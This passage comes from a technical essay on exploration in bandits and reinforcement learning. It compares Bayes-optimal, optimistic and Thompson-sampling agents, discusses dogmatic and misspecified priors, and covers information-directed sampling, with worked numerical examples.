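Kolter and Ng conclude that Bayesian exploration is not PAC-MDP. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it covers agents that add a bonus to an estimate, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent computes its choice from the Bellman equation. Their earlier lemma connects the two cases. It implies that learning is worth at most $2H^2/(1+n)$ to a Bayes-optimal agent for each visit to a state-action pair, so the agent explores no more eagerly than a bonus of that size would justify.

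Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior faces the same bandit and looks ten steps ahead, and the known action pays 0.747. After 10,000 trials of the uncertain action, ten successes in a row would raise its posterior mean by only about 0.00025. If the posterior mean is below 0.7467, no result in the next ten steps could make the uncertain action look better, so the agent takes the known one. At the next step it again looks ten steps ahead from the same belief, so it makes the same choice. The chance of a posterior mean that low after 10,000 trials is about 23%, so the agent ends up with the worse action at least that often.

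So the conclusion is correct for an agent with a fixed-length planning window. Gutin and Farias (2016), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, state the corresponding result for discounting. For any fixed discount factor, there is a two-armed bandit in which the Gittins policy's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This restates Rothschild's incomplete learning in terms of regret.

### When the plan covers the whole run

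Lattimore proved something that seems to contradict this. His agent starts from a flat Gaussian prior, which amounts to playing each arm once. It then plays the arm with the highest finite-horizon Gittins index, calculated for the rounds that are left. In every bandit with Gaussian noise of variance 1, its regret over $n$ rounds is at most

$$c \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \left( \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \Delta_i \right),$$

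where the constant $c$ is the same for all bandits. The worst-case regret over gaps is of order $\sqrt{Kn \ln n}$ for $K$ arms, plus the sum of the gaps. Both bounds have the same order as UCB1's. A policy designed to do well on average thus also does well in each environment separately.

The proof must account for the end of the run, where the Gittins bonus shrinks to zero and no longer offsets an underestimate of an arm's mean. Lattimore shows that by the halfway point the agent has very probably played some near-optimal arm often enough for that arm's average reward to be reliable. The agent then can't play clearly inferior arms many times in the second half.

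The index policy isn't exactly Bayes-optimal for a finite horizon, but Lattimore extends both bounds to the Bayes-optimal policy when there are two arms. He does so by showing that this policy never plays an arm whose upper confidence bound, computed with a suitable constant, is below the other arm's Gittins index. For more than two arms, the theorem covers only the index policy.

Lattimore's agent can still underestimate the best arm and abandon it, in which case its regret is proportional to $n$. But this happens with probability only of order $(\ln n)/(n\Delta^2)$. Since the loss is up to $n\Delta$, this case adds about $(\ln n)/\Delta$ to the expected regret.

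The two results differ in how far ahead the agent plans. After $s$ trials, an arm's average typically differs from its true mean by about $1/\sqrt{s}$. Over a planning window of $H$ steps, the agent can shift its estimate by at most about $H/s$. Once $s$ exceeds $H^2$, a typical error is larger than any correction the agent could make within the window. With a fixed window of 10 steps, this happens after about 100 trials. If the window covers a whole run of 10,000 rounds, it would take 100 million trials, more than the run contains.

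Kolter and Ng's agent keeps acting long after its planning window has become too short to correct such errors, whereas Lattimore's stops at the horizon it planned for. Lattimore's logarithmic regret bound describes a series of different agents, each planning for a longer run, while UCB1's describes a single agent that keeps going.

A Bayesian agent without a known end date can imitate this by becoming more patient. Gutin and Farias raise the discount factor with time, setting $\gamma_t = 1 - 1/t$, and use a simplified index. For an arm whose unknown mean $R$ has posterior mean $\hat\mu$, the index is the $\lambda$ that solves

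$$\lambda = \hat\mu + \gamma_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\lambda - R,\, 0)\right].$$

An arm's index is the sure reward per round that would be worth as much as playing the arm once, learning its exact mean, and then choosing permanently between the arm and the sure reward. The index is optimistic because one real play reveals less than the exact mean. With yes-or-no rewards and a uniform prior, the policy's regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including its constant, in every bandit with a single best arm.

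*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows a closer link still to confidence bounds. For Gaussian rewards, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the Gittins index approaches the level that the arm's true mean exceeds with probability $1-\gamma$ under the posterior. An agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ thus behaves roughly like a confidence-bound agent whose bound has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being below the arm's true mean. Holding $\gamma$ fixed corresponds to holding that chance fixed, and a confidence-bound agent that does this may also never retry a neglected arm.

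Russo warns that the equivalence holds only in the limit, and that upper confidence bounds can lead to wasteful exploration when rewards are very noisy and the horizon is short.

### When the agent only has to name the best action

The standards diverge further when rewards during the experiment don't matter. An experimenter divides $T$ samples among the arms and then recommends one. The loss, called *simple regret*, is the gap between the best arm's mean and the recommended arm's mean. Good frequentist algorithms reduce it exponentially in $T$ in any fixed environment. One of them, successive rejects, samples the remaining arms equally in each phase and then drops the worst.

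Komiyama (2022), in *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification*, showed that the Bayes-optimal algorithm's simple regret doesn't always shrink exponentially in $T$. His example has three arms with Gaussian rewards, two with mean 0 and one with a higher mean. The algorithm's simple regret there shrinks no faster than some power of $1/T$, which becomes arbitrarily worse than an exponential rate as $T$ grows.

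The failure begins when the best arm gives a very poor first result. The posterior probability that this arm is best becomes tiny, so sampling it again is worth almost nothing. The other two arms look nearly equal, and sampling them still has some value because the agent can't tell which is better. The agent uses all its remaining samples on those two and recommends one of them.

An agent that minimises average loss is right to drop unpromising arms early. Under a smooth prior, the top two arms are within $1/\sqrt{T}$ of each other with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The agent can't reliably separate arms that close, and confusing them adds up to about $1/\sqrt{T}$ to the loss. The average loss is therefore of order $1/T$, and nearly all of it comes from these cases. The Bayes-optimal agent drops an arm once its chance of being best is small compared with $1/T$, while a frequentist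 algorithm keeps sampling until the chance is exponentially small.

In practice the effect is tiny. The bad start in Komiyama's proof has a probability below $T^{-380}$. In his simulations of a simpler approximation, failures followed a first result whose probability was about $T^{-4}$, which is one in a trillion for 1,000 samples. The example also requires two arms to be exactly tied, which has probability zero under a continuous prior. Komiyama conjectures that the Bayes-optimal algorithm achieves an exponential rate in almost all environments.

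The reverse failure, in which an algorithm meets its guarantee in every environment but performs badly on average over a prior, happens more easily. Suppose the experimenter may take as many samples as needed but must name the best arm with an error probability of at most $\delta$. Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki (2024) proved in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* that any algorithm that meets this requirement in every environment with a unique best arm needs infinitely many samples on average over a Gaussian prior.

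Separating two arms with a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. If gaps below 0.01 have a prior probability of 1%, they add at least 100 samples to the average. Gaps below 0.001 then have a probability of about 0.1% and add at least 1,000. The contribution keeps growing as the gap shrinks.

In Jang and colleagues' example of three web designs, separating retention rates of 90% and 89% takes about 1,600 times as many users as separating 90% and 50%, though a site that chose the 89% design would lose very little. If the error probability only has to be below $\delta$ on average over the prior, the experimenter can stop sampling when the best designs are too close to tell apart. The expected number of samples is then finite, of order $1/\delta$ up to logarithmic factors.

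### Which guarantee suits which user

The Bayesian standard fits best when one operator runs many similar systems and cares about their total regret. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines for 100 rounds each, and every machine faces its own copy of the running example with $p = 0.001$. The fleet's expected regret is 50 if no machine tries its untested action and about 500 if every machine tries it once, so the company should prefer the Bayesian rule.

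The owner of a single machine may care more about the worst case, which is a loss of 50 under the Bayesian rule and 0.5 under the optimistic one. A supplier that has promised each customer a limit on losses needs the optimistic rule, because a good average across the fleet doesn't limit each owner's loss.

The answer changes again if the unknown is the same for all the machines. The company can then try the action once, on one machine, and use the result in 100,000 rounds. The trial has an expected gain of about 50 and an expected loss of 0.5, so a Bayesian operator would run it too.

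Designers therefore have to say whether a new deployment means a new environment. Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction for robots in *Bayes-CPACE*. BEB assumes that the agent stays in one unknown MDP and keeps what it has learned after every restart. Their algorithm, also called Bayes-CPACE, prepares a policy in advance for a set of possible MDPs, any of which may come up after a restart. BEB's assumption fits a robot that maps one building over several months, while Bayes-CPACE's fits a model of robot sold into thousands of buildings.

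Lattimore's agent requires the length of the run, $n$, in advance, which suits a clinical trial with a fixed number of patients. UCB1 does not require $n$, and its bound holds at every $n$, so it suits a service with no planned end.

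## How much depends on the prior?

A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as the length of the run. In the running example, a bad prior can make the agent miss one better action. When one action can affect all later rewards, a bad prior can do far more damage by making the agent follow almost any policy indefinitely.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start from AIXI's usual kind of prior over all computable environments. Weighting these environments by the prior gives a mixture $\xi$. They pick any computable policy $\pi$, for example "always take action A", and add one more environment, $\nu$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. Once the agent deviates, the reward in $\nu$ is 0 forever.

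The new prior, called the *dogmatic prior*, gives $\nu$ weight $1/2$ and $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/2$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 91% and 9% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Every computable environment still has positive probability.

The proof that the agent conforms to $\pi$ is short. Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1.

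1. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged.
2. If the agent deviates, it gets 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Deviating is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
3. If the agent keeps to $\pi$, it expects the same reward under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. Whenever that expectation is above $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice.

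With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects doing so to earn more than a tenth of the maximum reward. Suppose its task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. The agent keeps following $\pi$, although guessing at random would be right half the time.

In a small grid experiment in *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) gave an agent a prior that assigned a high probability to traps in the squares next to its starting corner. The agent lost 1 unit of reward per step by waiting, and would have lost 5 per step forever in a trap. It stayed in the corner for the whole run, although the grid contained no traps.

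The prior doesn't have to be extreme to make an agent conform. Suppose an agent earns $v$ per round and believes that deviating will change its reward forever, to 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise to the maximum of 1. Deviating has an expected value of $1-q$ per round, so the agent conforms if $q > 1-v$. An agent that earns half the maximum conforms for any $q$ above 1/2.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition. In the running example, patience makes an agent more willing to experiment because the agent loses only one round if a trial fails, but here it also loses every later round.

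Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds. With two actions, it works as if someone had tossed a fair coin for each round in advance and, on heads, swapped the agent's action for the other one. The environment is equally likely to receive either action whatever the agent does, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic one because it has to fit the agent's lifetime. If the designer extends the lifetime without changing the prior, the result no longer holds.

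### When data can correct a prior

In a Gaussian bandit, the prior's influence fades. Suppose an arm's rewards have a variance of 1, and the agent's prior for the arm's mean has mean $\nu_0$ and variance 1. After $s$ trials with an average reward of $\bar{x}$, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\nu_0 + s\bar{x}}{1+s}.$$

The prior counts as much as one observation, so after 99 trials it supplies only 1% of the estimate.

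The agent can correct a pessimistic prior only by trying the arm. Suppose a known arm averages 0, a new arm's true mean is 1, and 1,000 rounds remain. By Lattimore's approximation, the Bayesian bonus for the untried arm is about 2.3. If the prior mean is −2, the agent tries the arm, and three results near 1 raise the posterior mean to about 0.25. If the prior mean is −4, the agent never tries it. A first trial would be worthwhile only in a run of more than half a million rounds.

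A long enough run can overcome any such prior mean, because the bonus grows without limit as the run gets longer. This works because a failed trial loses a fixed amount of reward and the agent can go back to the known arm. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for $t$ rounds and then switches to the optimal policy can expect almost as much reward from then on as one that behaved optimally throughout, with the difference vanishing as $t$ grows.

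The real environment may be recoverable without the agent believing it is, as with the agent in the corner, so the prior has to reflect recoverability too. Leike and Hutter mention one class, the ergodic MDPs, where no choice of positive weights can do lasting damage. In these environments, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. If it also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy's value converges to the best achievable.

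Bandit arms are also independent in that playing one doesn't change the rewards of the others, whereas under the dogmatic prior, a single deviation changes the reward of every later action. Statistical independence, however, can make an error last longer. An agent that treats two prices as unrelated learns nothing about one from sales at the other, but a prior that links similar prices lets it correct its opinion of a price it has never charged.

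The last condition is how much probability the prior assigns to an action being good. The threshold in the running example shows that a positive probability isn't enough by itself.

### How the loss grows with the error

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured the loss for Thompson sampling. They describe the error in the prior by the *total variation distance* $\kappa$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the assumed prior give to any event. For mean rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ rounds, using the wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

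$$2H^2\kappa$$

in expected total reward, compared with using the right one.

In any round, the two posteriors differ by at most $2\kappa$ on average, so the two versions of the agent choose differently with probability at most $2\kappa$. Over $H$ rounds, their histories diverge with probability at most $2H\kappa$, and the loss when they do is at most $H$, so the expected loss is at most $2H^2\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, this bound is 2 of a possible 10 units over 10 rounds, but 50 of a possible 50 over 50 rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors that cause a loss of about $H^2\kappa/2$ when there are many more arms than rounds, so quadratic growth with the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case.

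The bound for Thompson sampling doesn't extend to every rule that uses a prior. If a rule always plays an arm when the prior gives it any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change the rule's behavior. The Bayes-optimal policy doesn't have this problem. Total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so replacing one prior with another changes any policy's expected reward by at most $\kappa H$. The policy that is optimal under the wrong prior is therefore at most $2\kappa H$ worse than the best policy under the right one. With $H = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, it loses at most 0.2, while the bound for Thompson sampling is 20.

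Small errors in the prior thus cause little loss on average, but the dogmatic prior is a very large error. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it moves about 91% of the probability to one environment, and a bound of $2\kappa H$ then does not rule out the agent losing everything.

An agent can have low regret on average over the true prior and still have high regret in one environment. Liu and Li studied a Thompson sampling agent that knows two possible models of a two-armed bandit and gives the true one a prior probability $p$ (*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, 2015). In the worst case, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. Ignoring constants, the first formula gives a regret of about 141 over 10,000 rounds for $p = 0.5$ and 1,000 for $p = 0.01$.

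For a fixed $p$, this regret still grows more slowly than $T$, because Thompson sampling always has some chance of sampling the true model. But if $p$ is as small as $1/T$, the formula gives $T$, so with a bad enough prior the average regret per round may never shrink. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that the usual guarantees that hold for Thompson sampling in every environment assume diffuse priors.

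Simchowitz and colleagues remark that over very long horizons a "grain of truth", meaning any positive prior probability for the true environment, is enough. This is reasonable for Thompson sampling in a bandit, but it does not hold for all Bayesian agents. An agent with the dogmatic prior can fail to explore even though that prior gives every computable environment positive probability.

An agent that is confident in the wrong action loses reward even if it later recovers. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, consider a doctor choosing among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug. A model fitted to the whole population gives one dose an 80% chance of being best, but a different dose is best for this patient. If the success rates of the best dose and the others differ by 0.2, any rule that favours the doses it considers more likely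 to be best must lose at least 6 successes, equivalent to about 30 treatments with an inferior dose, before it can identify the right dose with 99% confidence.

The minimum number of treatments grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. Raising the model's confidence from 80% to 99.9% increases the minimum from 30 to about 47. The actual number can be higher, and a Bayes-optimal doctor with few patients left might never test the right dose.

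A prior that is too wide does much less harm. In *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026) studied Thompson sampling in a *linear bandit*, where each action is a list of $d$ numbers and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. They prove that the width of the prior adds a one-off amount to the regret and doesn't multiply the regret for the rest of the run. With 10 weights, noise of standard deviation 1, actions of length at most 1 and 10,000 rounds, the long-run term in their bound is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The one-off term is about 32 if each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and about 316 if it is 10. An earlier bound gave more than 30,000 for the wider prior.

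Their theorem assumes that the wide prior is correct, so it doesn't directly cover a designer who widens a prior to be safe, but it suggests that doing so does little harm. Moderate errors in the prior can also do little harm in practice. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tunes an experiment for arms whose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, and finds only a small loss when the true standard deviation is anywhere from 0.09 to 0.21.

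### What optimism assumes

Changing the prior weights on environments does not affect an agent that considers only whether each environment fits the data. Given the same environments as the dogmatic agent, an optimist would deviate from $\pi$, because deviating yields a reward of 1 at every later step in some environment consistent with its experience. An optimist goes wrong when its assumptions exclude the true environment.

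R-max assumes a maximum reward, $R_{\max}$. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.4 in the running example, where one trial of each action is enough to learn its reward. If the agent happens to take the known action first, it gets 0.5. Its model predicts only 0.4 from the untested action, so the agent never tries that action, and loses 0.5 per round if that action is good. Raising $R_{\max}$ to the highest reward seen so far wouldn't reliably help, because the two actions would then only tie at 0.5.

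A reward limit $R_{\max}$ above the current reward can also be too low if exploring requires travel. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 per step, plans 100 steps ahead, and must cross 20 steps without reward to reach an unknown action. Exploring can average at most $0.8R_{\max}$ per step over the plan, so the agent stays where it is if $R_{\max}$ is below 0.625, even if the unknown action actually gives a reward of 1.

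Setting $R_{\max}$ far too high doesn't stop the agent from exploring, but it can make the agent lose a lot of reward in the process. The earlier agent earns 0.9 per step and stays where it is because the nearest unknown action is 20 steps away. With a limit of 100 instead of 1, it expects to average 80 per step by going there, so it goes. If it needs 1,000 visits and each requires a new trip, it gives up about 18,000 units of reward to explore one action.

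Raising $R_{\max}$ also weakens the guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.05, raising it from 1 to 100 lowers the minimum chance that a disappointing plan reaches something unknown from 5% to 0.05%. The number of visits the proof requires grows with the cube of $R_{\max}$, so it becomes a million times larger. Aslanides describes a similar effect in a planner that uses a UCB rule to decide which plans to simulate. The planner divides each plan's value by the largest possible value, so if that maximum is far too high, the exploration bonus dominates the choice.

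An upper confidence bound depends on how much noise the agent assumes. Suppose one arm has a known reward of 0, and a new arm gives Gaussian rewards with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The new arm's first reward is −1 or less about 7% of the time. If it is exactly −1, an agent that assumes a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$ tries the new arm again once that arm's bonus in round $t$, $\hat\sigma\sqrt{2\ln t}$, exceeds 1.

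| Assumed standard deviation | Rounds played before the second trial |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 |
| 0.1 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

With an assumed value of 0.25, the agent loses about 1,490 units of reward before it tries the better arm again. With 0.1, it never tries that arm again in practice, although in theory its bonus grows without limit.

Smaller errors matter most for algorithms that explore as little as the theory allows. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that when UCB algorithms are tuned to reach Lai and Robbins's minimum, even a slight error in the assumed reward distributions can make regret grow much faster than logarithmically. By the rough argument for that minimum, the agent collects just enough evidence to make the chance of wrongly abandoning an arm about $1/n$. If it assumes half the true variance,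 it collects half the evidence it needs, and the chance of this error rises to about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each such error adds regret proportional to $n$, so expected regret grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

Fan and Glynn show that more exploration protects against such errors. In a bandit, overstating the noise adds much less regret than understating it. An algorithm that assumes twice the true standard deviation tries each inferior arm about four times as often, but its regret still grows only logarithmically.

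Old data can mislead an optimistic agent in the same way a bad prior misleads a Bayesian one. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) adapts KL-UCB, a relative of UCB1 with tighter confidence bounds, to start with 500 results per arm from an earlier, different problem. The designer has to state a limit on how far each arm's mean may have moved since then. In one test the best arm's mean is 0.6 and the second-best arm's is 0.5. Regret stays logarithmic if the stated limit allows the best arm a mean between 0.5 and 0.6, but grows linearly if it allows at most 0.5, because the agent then plays the second-best arm in almost every round.

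The assumed class of environments can also be wrong. If the best linear fit in a linear bandit with $d$ features still misses the true mean rewards by up to $\epsilon$, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound on regret of order $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ over $T$ rounds. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, this is about 0.05 per round, ignoring constants, however long the agent learns. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the logarithmic regret of many optimistic algorithms to a single condition, valid confidence bounds, and notes that standard linear algorithms lose this guarantee when the model's error is unbounded. Bayesian agents also need a model class, and according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), it is still poorly understood how Thompson sampling behaves when that class is wrong.

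### Is a bad prior the designer's fault?

A defender of the Bayesian rule can reply that these failures come from the inputs. An agent that assigns a 91% probability to permanent punishment is right to avoid it, and R-max also fails if its designer gives it the wrong maximum reward.

In bandits this reply is largely convincing. A designer can use a wide prior and a long horizon, or estimate the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues show how to do this for arms with yes-or-no rewards when many tasks come from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. But their method plays every arm at least twice in some of the tasks, however unpromising it looks, so the designer gets a good prior by imposing exploration that might not have happened under the Bayesian rule.

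For a general agent such as AIXI, the reply is weaker, because nobody has found a neutral default prior. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that some choices of machine make this prior dogmatic. Requiring the machine to run ordinary programs with little extra code doesn't exclude those choices. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine that produces a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ needs only 10 extra bits.

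The same choice of machine does little harm to an agent that only predicts. When the sequence to be predicted is deterministic and computable, changing the machine changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, because the data arrive whatever the agent believes. An acting agent with the same prior may never see the data that would correct the designer's error, because its decision rule may never select the actions that would produce those data.

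Some wrong assumptions behind optimism are easier to detect. The agent with $R_{\max} = 0.4$ receives 0.5, which proves the limit false, and repeated trials of any arm reveal how noisy its rewards are. But the agent that stays at home with a limit of 0.6, like the dogmatic agent, observes nothing that contradicts its assumption.

A designer may even want an agent that avoids the unknown. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes an agent with a broad prior under which any event that has not yet happened might bring the worst possible reward from then on. The agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who takes over for a shrinking share of the time.

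## When does optimism skip the more informative experiment?

An optimistic agent takes an action only if that action is best in some environment that fits its data. It therefore never takes an action it knows to be inferior, even if the result would show which of the other actions is best.

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a simple example. One of $K$ candidate actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Another action, numbered 0, gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good candidate. Action 0 never gives more than 1/2, so it can't be the best action, but one trial of it reveals $\theta$.

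With $K = 100$, an optimist tries the candidates one at a time and loses 49.5 units on average before it finds the good one. An agent that starts with action 0 loses less than 1. Even an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward would start with action 0, because its expected reward is about 0.026 and each candidate's is only 0.01.

The informative actions can also be certain to have low mean rewards. In the "cheating code" example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, ordinary actions have mean rewards between 0 and 1, and each cheating action has a mean of 0 or −1, which encodes one binary digit of the best action's number. Trying ten cheating actions, a few times each if rewards are noisy, identifies the best of 1,024 ordinary actions. An upper-confidence-bound agent avoids the cheating actions because their means can't exceed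 0.

### Three actions and two unknown weights

*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows the same problem in a linear bandit with only three actions and two unknown weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. The true weights are $\theta = (1, 0)$, $a$ is a constant above 1, and $\varepsilon$ is small.

| Action | Mean reward | True value |
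|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = (1, 0)$ | $\theta_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = (0, 1)$ | $\theta_2$ | 0 |
| $x_3 = (1-\varepsilon, a\varepsilon)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\theta_1 + a\varepsilon\theta_2$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |

An agent with low regret plays $x_1$ in most rounds, so it soon learns that $\theta_1$ is about 1. Then $x_3$ can be better than $x_1$ only if $\theta_2$ is above $1/a$, and the agent has to rule that out. By the rough argument for Lai and Robbins's minimum, this takes $\ln n$ units of evidence. A trial whose mean reward differs by $\delta$ between the two possibilities supplies $\delta^2/2$ units on average.

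- For $x_2$ the difference is $1/a$, so the agent needs $2a^2 \ln n$ trials. Each loses 1, and the regret is $2a^2 \ln n$.
- For $x_3$ the difference is only $\varepsilon$, so the agent needs $(2/\varepsilon^2) \ln n$ trials. Each loses $\varepsilon$, and the regret is $(2/\varepsilon) \ln n$.

With $a = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the coefficients of $\ln n$ are 8 and 2,000. Over a billion rounds, the regret is about 166 with $x_2$ and 41,000 without it. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that $2a^2 \ln n$ is the best achievable leading term when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

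An optimist tries $x_2$ for a while and then stops. Let $s$ be the highest value of $\theta_2$ still consistent with the data. With $a = 2$, the optimist values $x_1$ at about 1, $x_2$ at $s$, and $x_3$ at about $1 - \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon s$. It therefore plays $x_2$ while $s$ is above about 1, $x_3$ while $s$ is between 0.5 and 1, and $x_1$ once $s$ is below 0.5. It relies on $x_3$ to bring $s$ down from 1 to 0.5, even though one trial of $x_2$ provides as much evidence about $\theta_2$ as 250,000 trials of $x_3$.

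With the tightest valid confidence bounds, the optimist plays $x_2$ about $2 \ln n$ times, a quarter of the $8 \ln n$ trials it needs. It gets the remaining evidence from $x_3$, which takes about $1.5 \times 10^6 \ln n$ trials and adds about $1{,}500 \ln n$ to the regret.

Wider confidence bounds would make the agent try $x_2$ more often, but they don't solve the problem. Lattimore and Szepesvári choose $a$ to suit the width of the bounds and prove that every consistent optimistic algorithm with bounds of the usual form has regret of order $(1/\varepsilon) \ln n$. The best achievable regret doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so an optimistic algorithm can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor.

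### Acting on a single draw

Thompson sampling doesn't solve this problem either. The agent samples one environment from its posterior and takes the best action for that environment, so it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. In the first example, that probability is zero for action 0, so the agent never takes it.

In the three-action example, the agent plays $x_2$ only when it draws a $\theta_2$ above about 1, and $x_3$ when it draws one between 0.5 and 1. Suppose it estimates $\theta_2$ to be 0, based on as much evidence as 20 trials of $x_2$ would give. It plays $x_3$ in about 1.3% of rounds and $x_2$ in about four rounds per million, so nearly all its exploration uses the less informative action. Lattimore and Szepesvári only sketch the argument for Thompson sampling.

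Thompson sampling and UCB are also close in theory. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that existing proofs for UCB algorithms give bounds on the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, even though it doesn't compute confidence bounds. A UCB proof relies on the chosen action's upper confidence bound being at least as high as the best action's. Under Thompson sampling, the chosen action and the best action have the same probability distribution given the data, so their upper confidence bounds are equal on average.

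In MDPs, however, Thompson sampling can learn much faster than the usual optimistic algorithms. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves regret bounds for a version that draws an MDP and follows the best policy for it. *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) explains the advantage with two examples.

In the first example, an agent chooses between two roads at the start of each episode. One gives a total reward of 1 for certain. The other has $\tau$ steps with unknown mean rewards, which under the posterior are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $0.25/\sqrt{\tau}$. Variances add, so the road's total value has a standard deviation of 0.25, whatever $\tau$ is. This total must be more than four standard deviations above its mean to beat the certain reward, so Thompson sampling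 takes the uncertain road in only about one episode in 32,000.

An optimistic agent that adds two standard deviations to the road's total value would value the road at 0.5 and avoid it. But UCRL2 and similar algorithms make an optimistic assumption about each step separately, which amounts to adding up the steps' standard deviations. With 100 steps and a bonus of 0.05 for each, the total bonus is 5, so the agent takes the uncertain road. If its current uncertainty comes from $m$ earlier trips, the total bonus will fall to 1 after about $25m$ trips in all.

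Using a smaller bonus fixes this error but causes another. If the bonus is cut to a tenth of its size, the 100-step road gets the correct bonus of 0.5. But if the uncertain road has a single step whose value has a standard deviation of 4, its bonus is only 0.8, and the agent rejects it even though it has a 40% chance of being better.

In the second example, an action leads to one of $N$ states with equal probability, and the agent is independently uncertain about the value of each. The errors partly cancel when averaged, but common optimistic algorithms average the bonuses, as if every state could have its highest plausible value at once. In a sampled environment, some values are too high and others too low.

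These two examples are a weaker objection to optimism than the three-action example, where correct confidence bounds don't help. As Osband and Van Roy acknowledge, an optimistic algorithm could combine the uncertainties correctly in these two examples, although the computation might be intractable.

### Putting a price on information

An agent that is to play $x_2$ or action 0 must give credit for what a trial reveals about the other actions. Russo and Van Roy's method for this is *information-directed sampling* (IDS). In each round, the agent does the following:

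1. For each action, it computes the expected regret $\Delta(a)$, which is the expected reward of the best action, whichever that is, minus the expected reward of $a$.
2. It computes the information gain $g(a)$, which is how much it expects a trial of $a$ to reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the posterior probability that action $i$ is best.
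3. It finds the probabilities $\pi$ of choosing each action that minimise the *information ratio*

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are the averages under $\pi$. It never needs to mix more than two actions.

4. It draws an action with these probabilities, observes the result and updates its posterior.

In the example with 100 candidates, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.974 and an information gain of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, so its ratio is 0.21. Each candidate has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of 0.056, so its ratio is 17.5. The agent takes action 0 because its ratio is lower.

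An IDS agent values only information about which action is best. Suppose a shop can display any set of products and sees which one a customer prefers. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then finds her favourite. An agent that valued all information about her tastes might hide the favourite to learn which product she likes second best. An IDS agent gains nothing from hiding it, because it already knows that displaying everything is best.

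### How this differs from exact value of information

The exact value of information is measured in future reward, so it depends on how many rounds are left. Information-directed sampling (IDS) measures information by entropy and looks only one observation ahead. Russo and Van Roy present IDS as a tractable substitute for the Bayes-optimal policy.

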